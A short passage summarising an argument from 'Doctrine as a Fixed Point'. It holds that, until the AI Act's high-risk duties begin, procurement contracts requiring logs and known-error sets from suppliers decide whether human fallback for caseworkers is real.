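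*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the AI Act's first high-risk duties start in December 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real. An office that buys software now could require the supplier to provide full logs and a new set of known errors with every major update. The supplier would probably refuse to guarantee what share of the errors caseworkers would catch, since it doesn't decide how many claims each of them gets, so the office would have to run the test itself.
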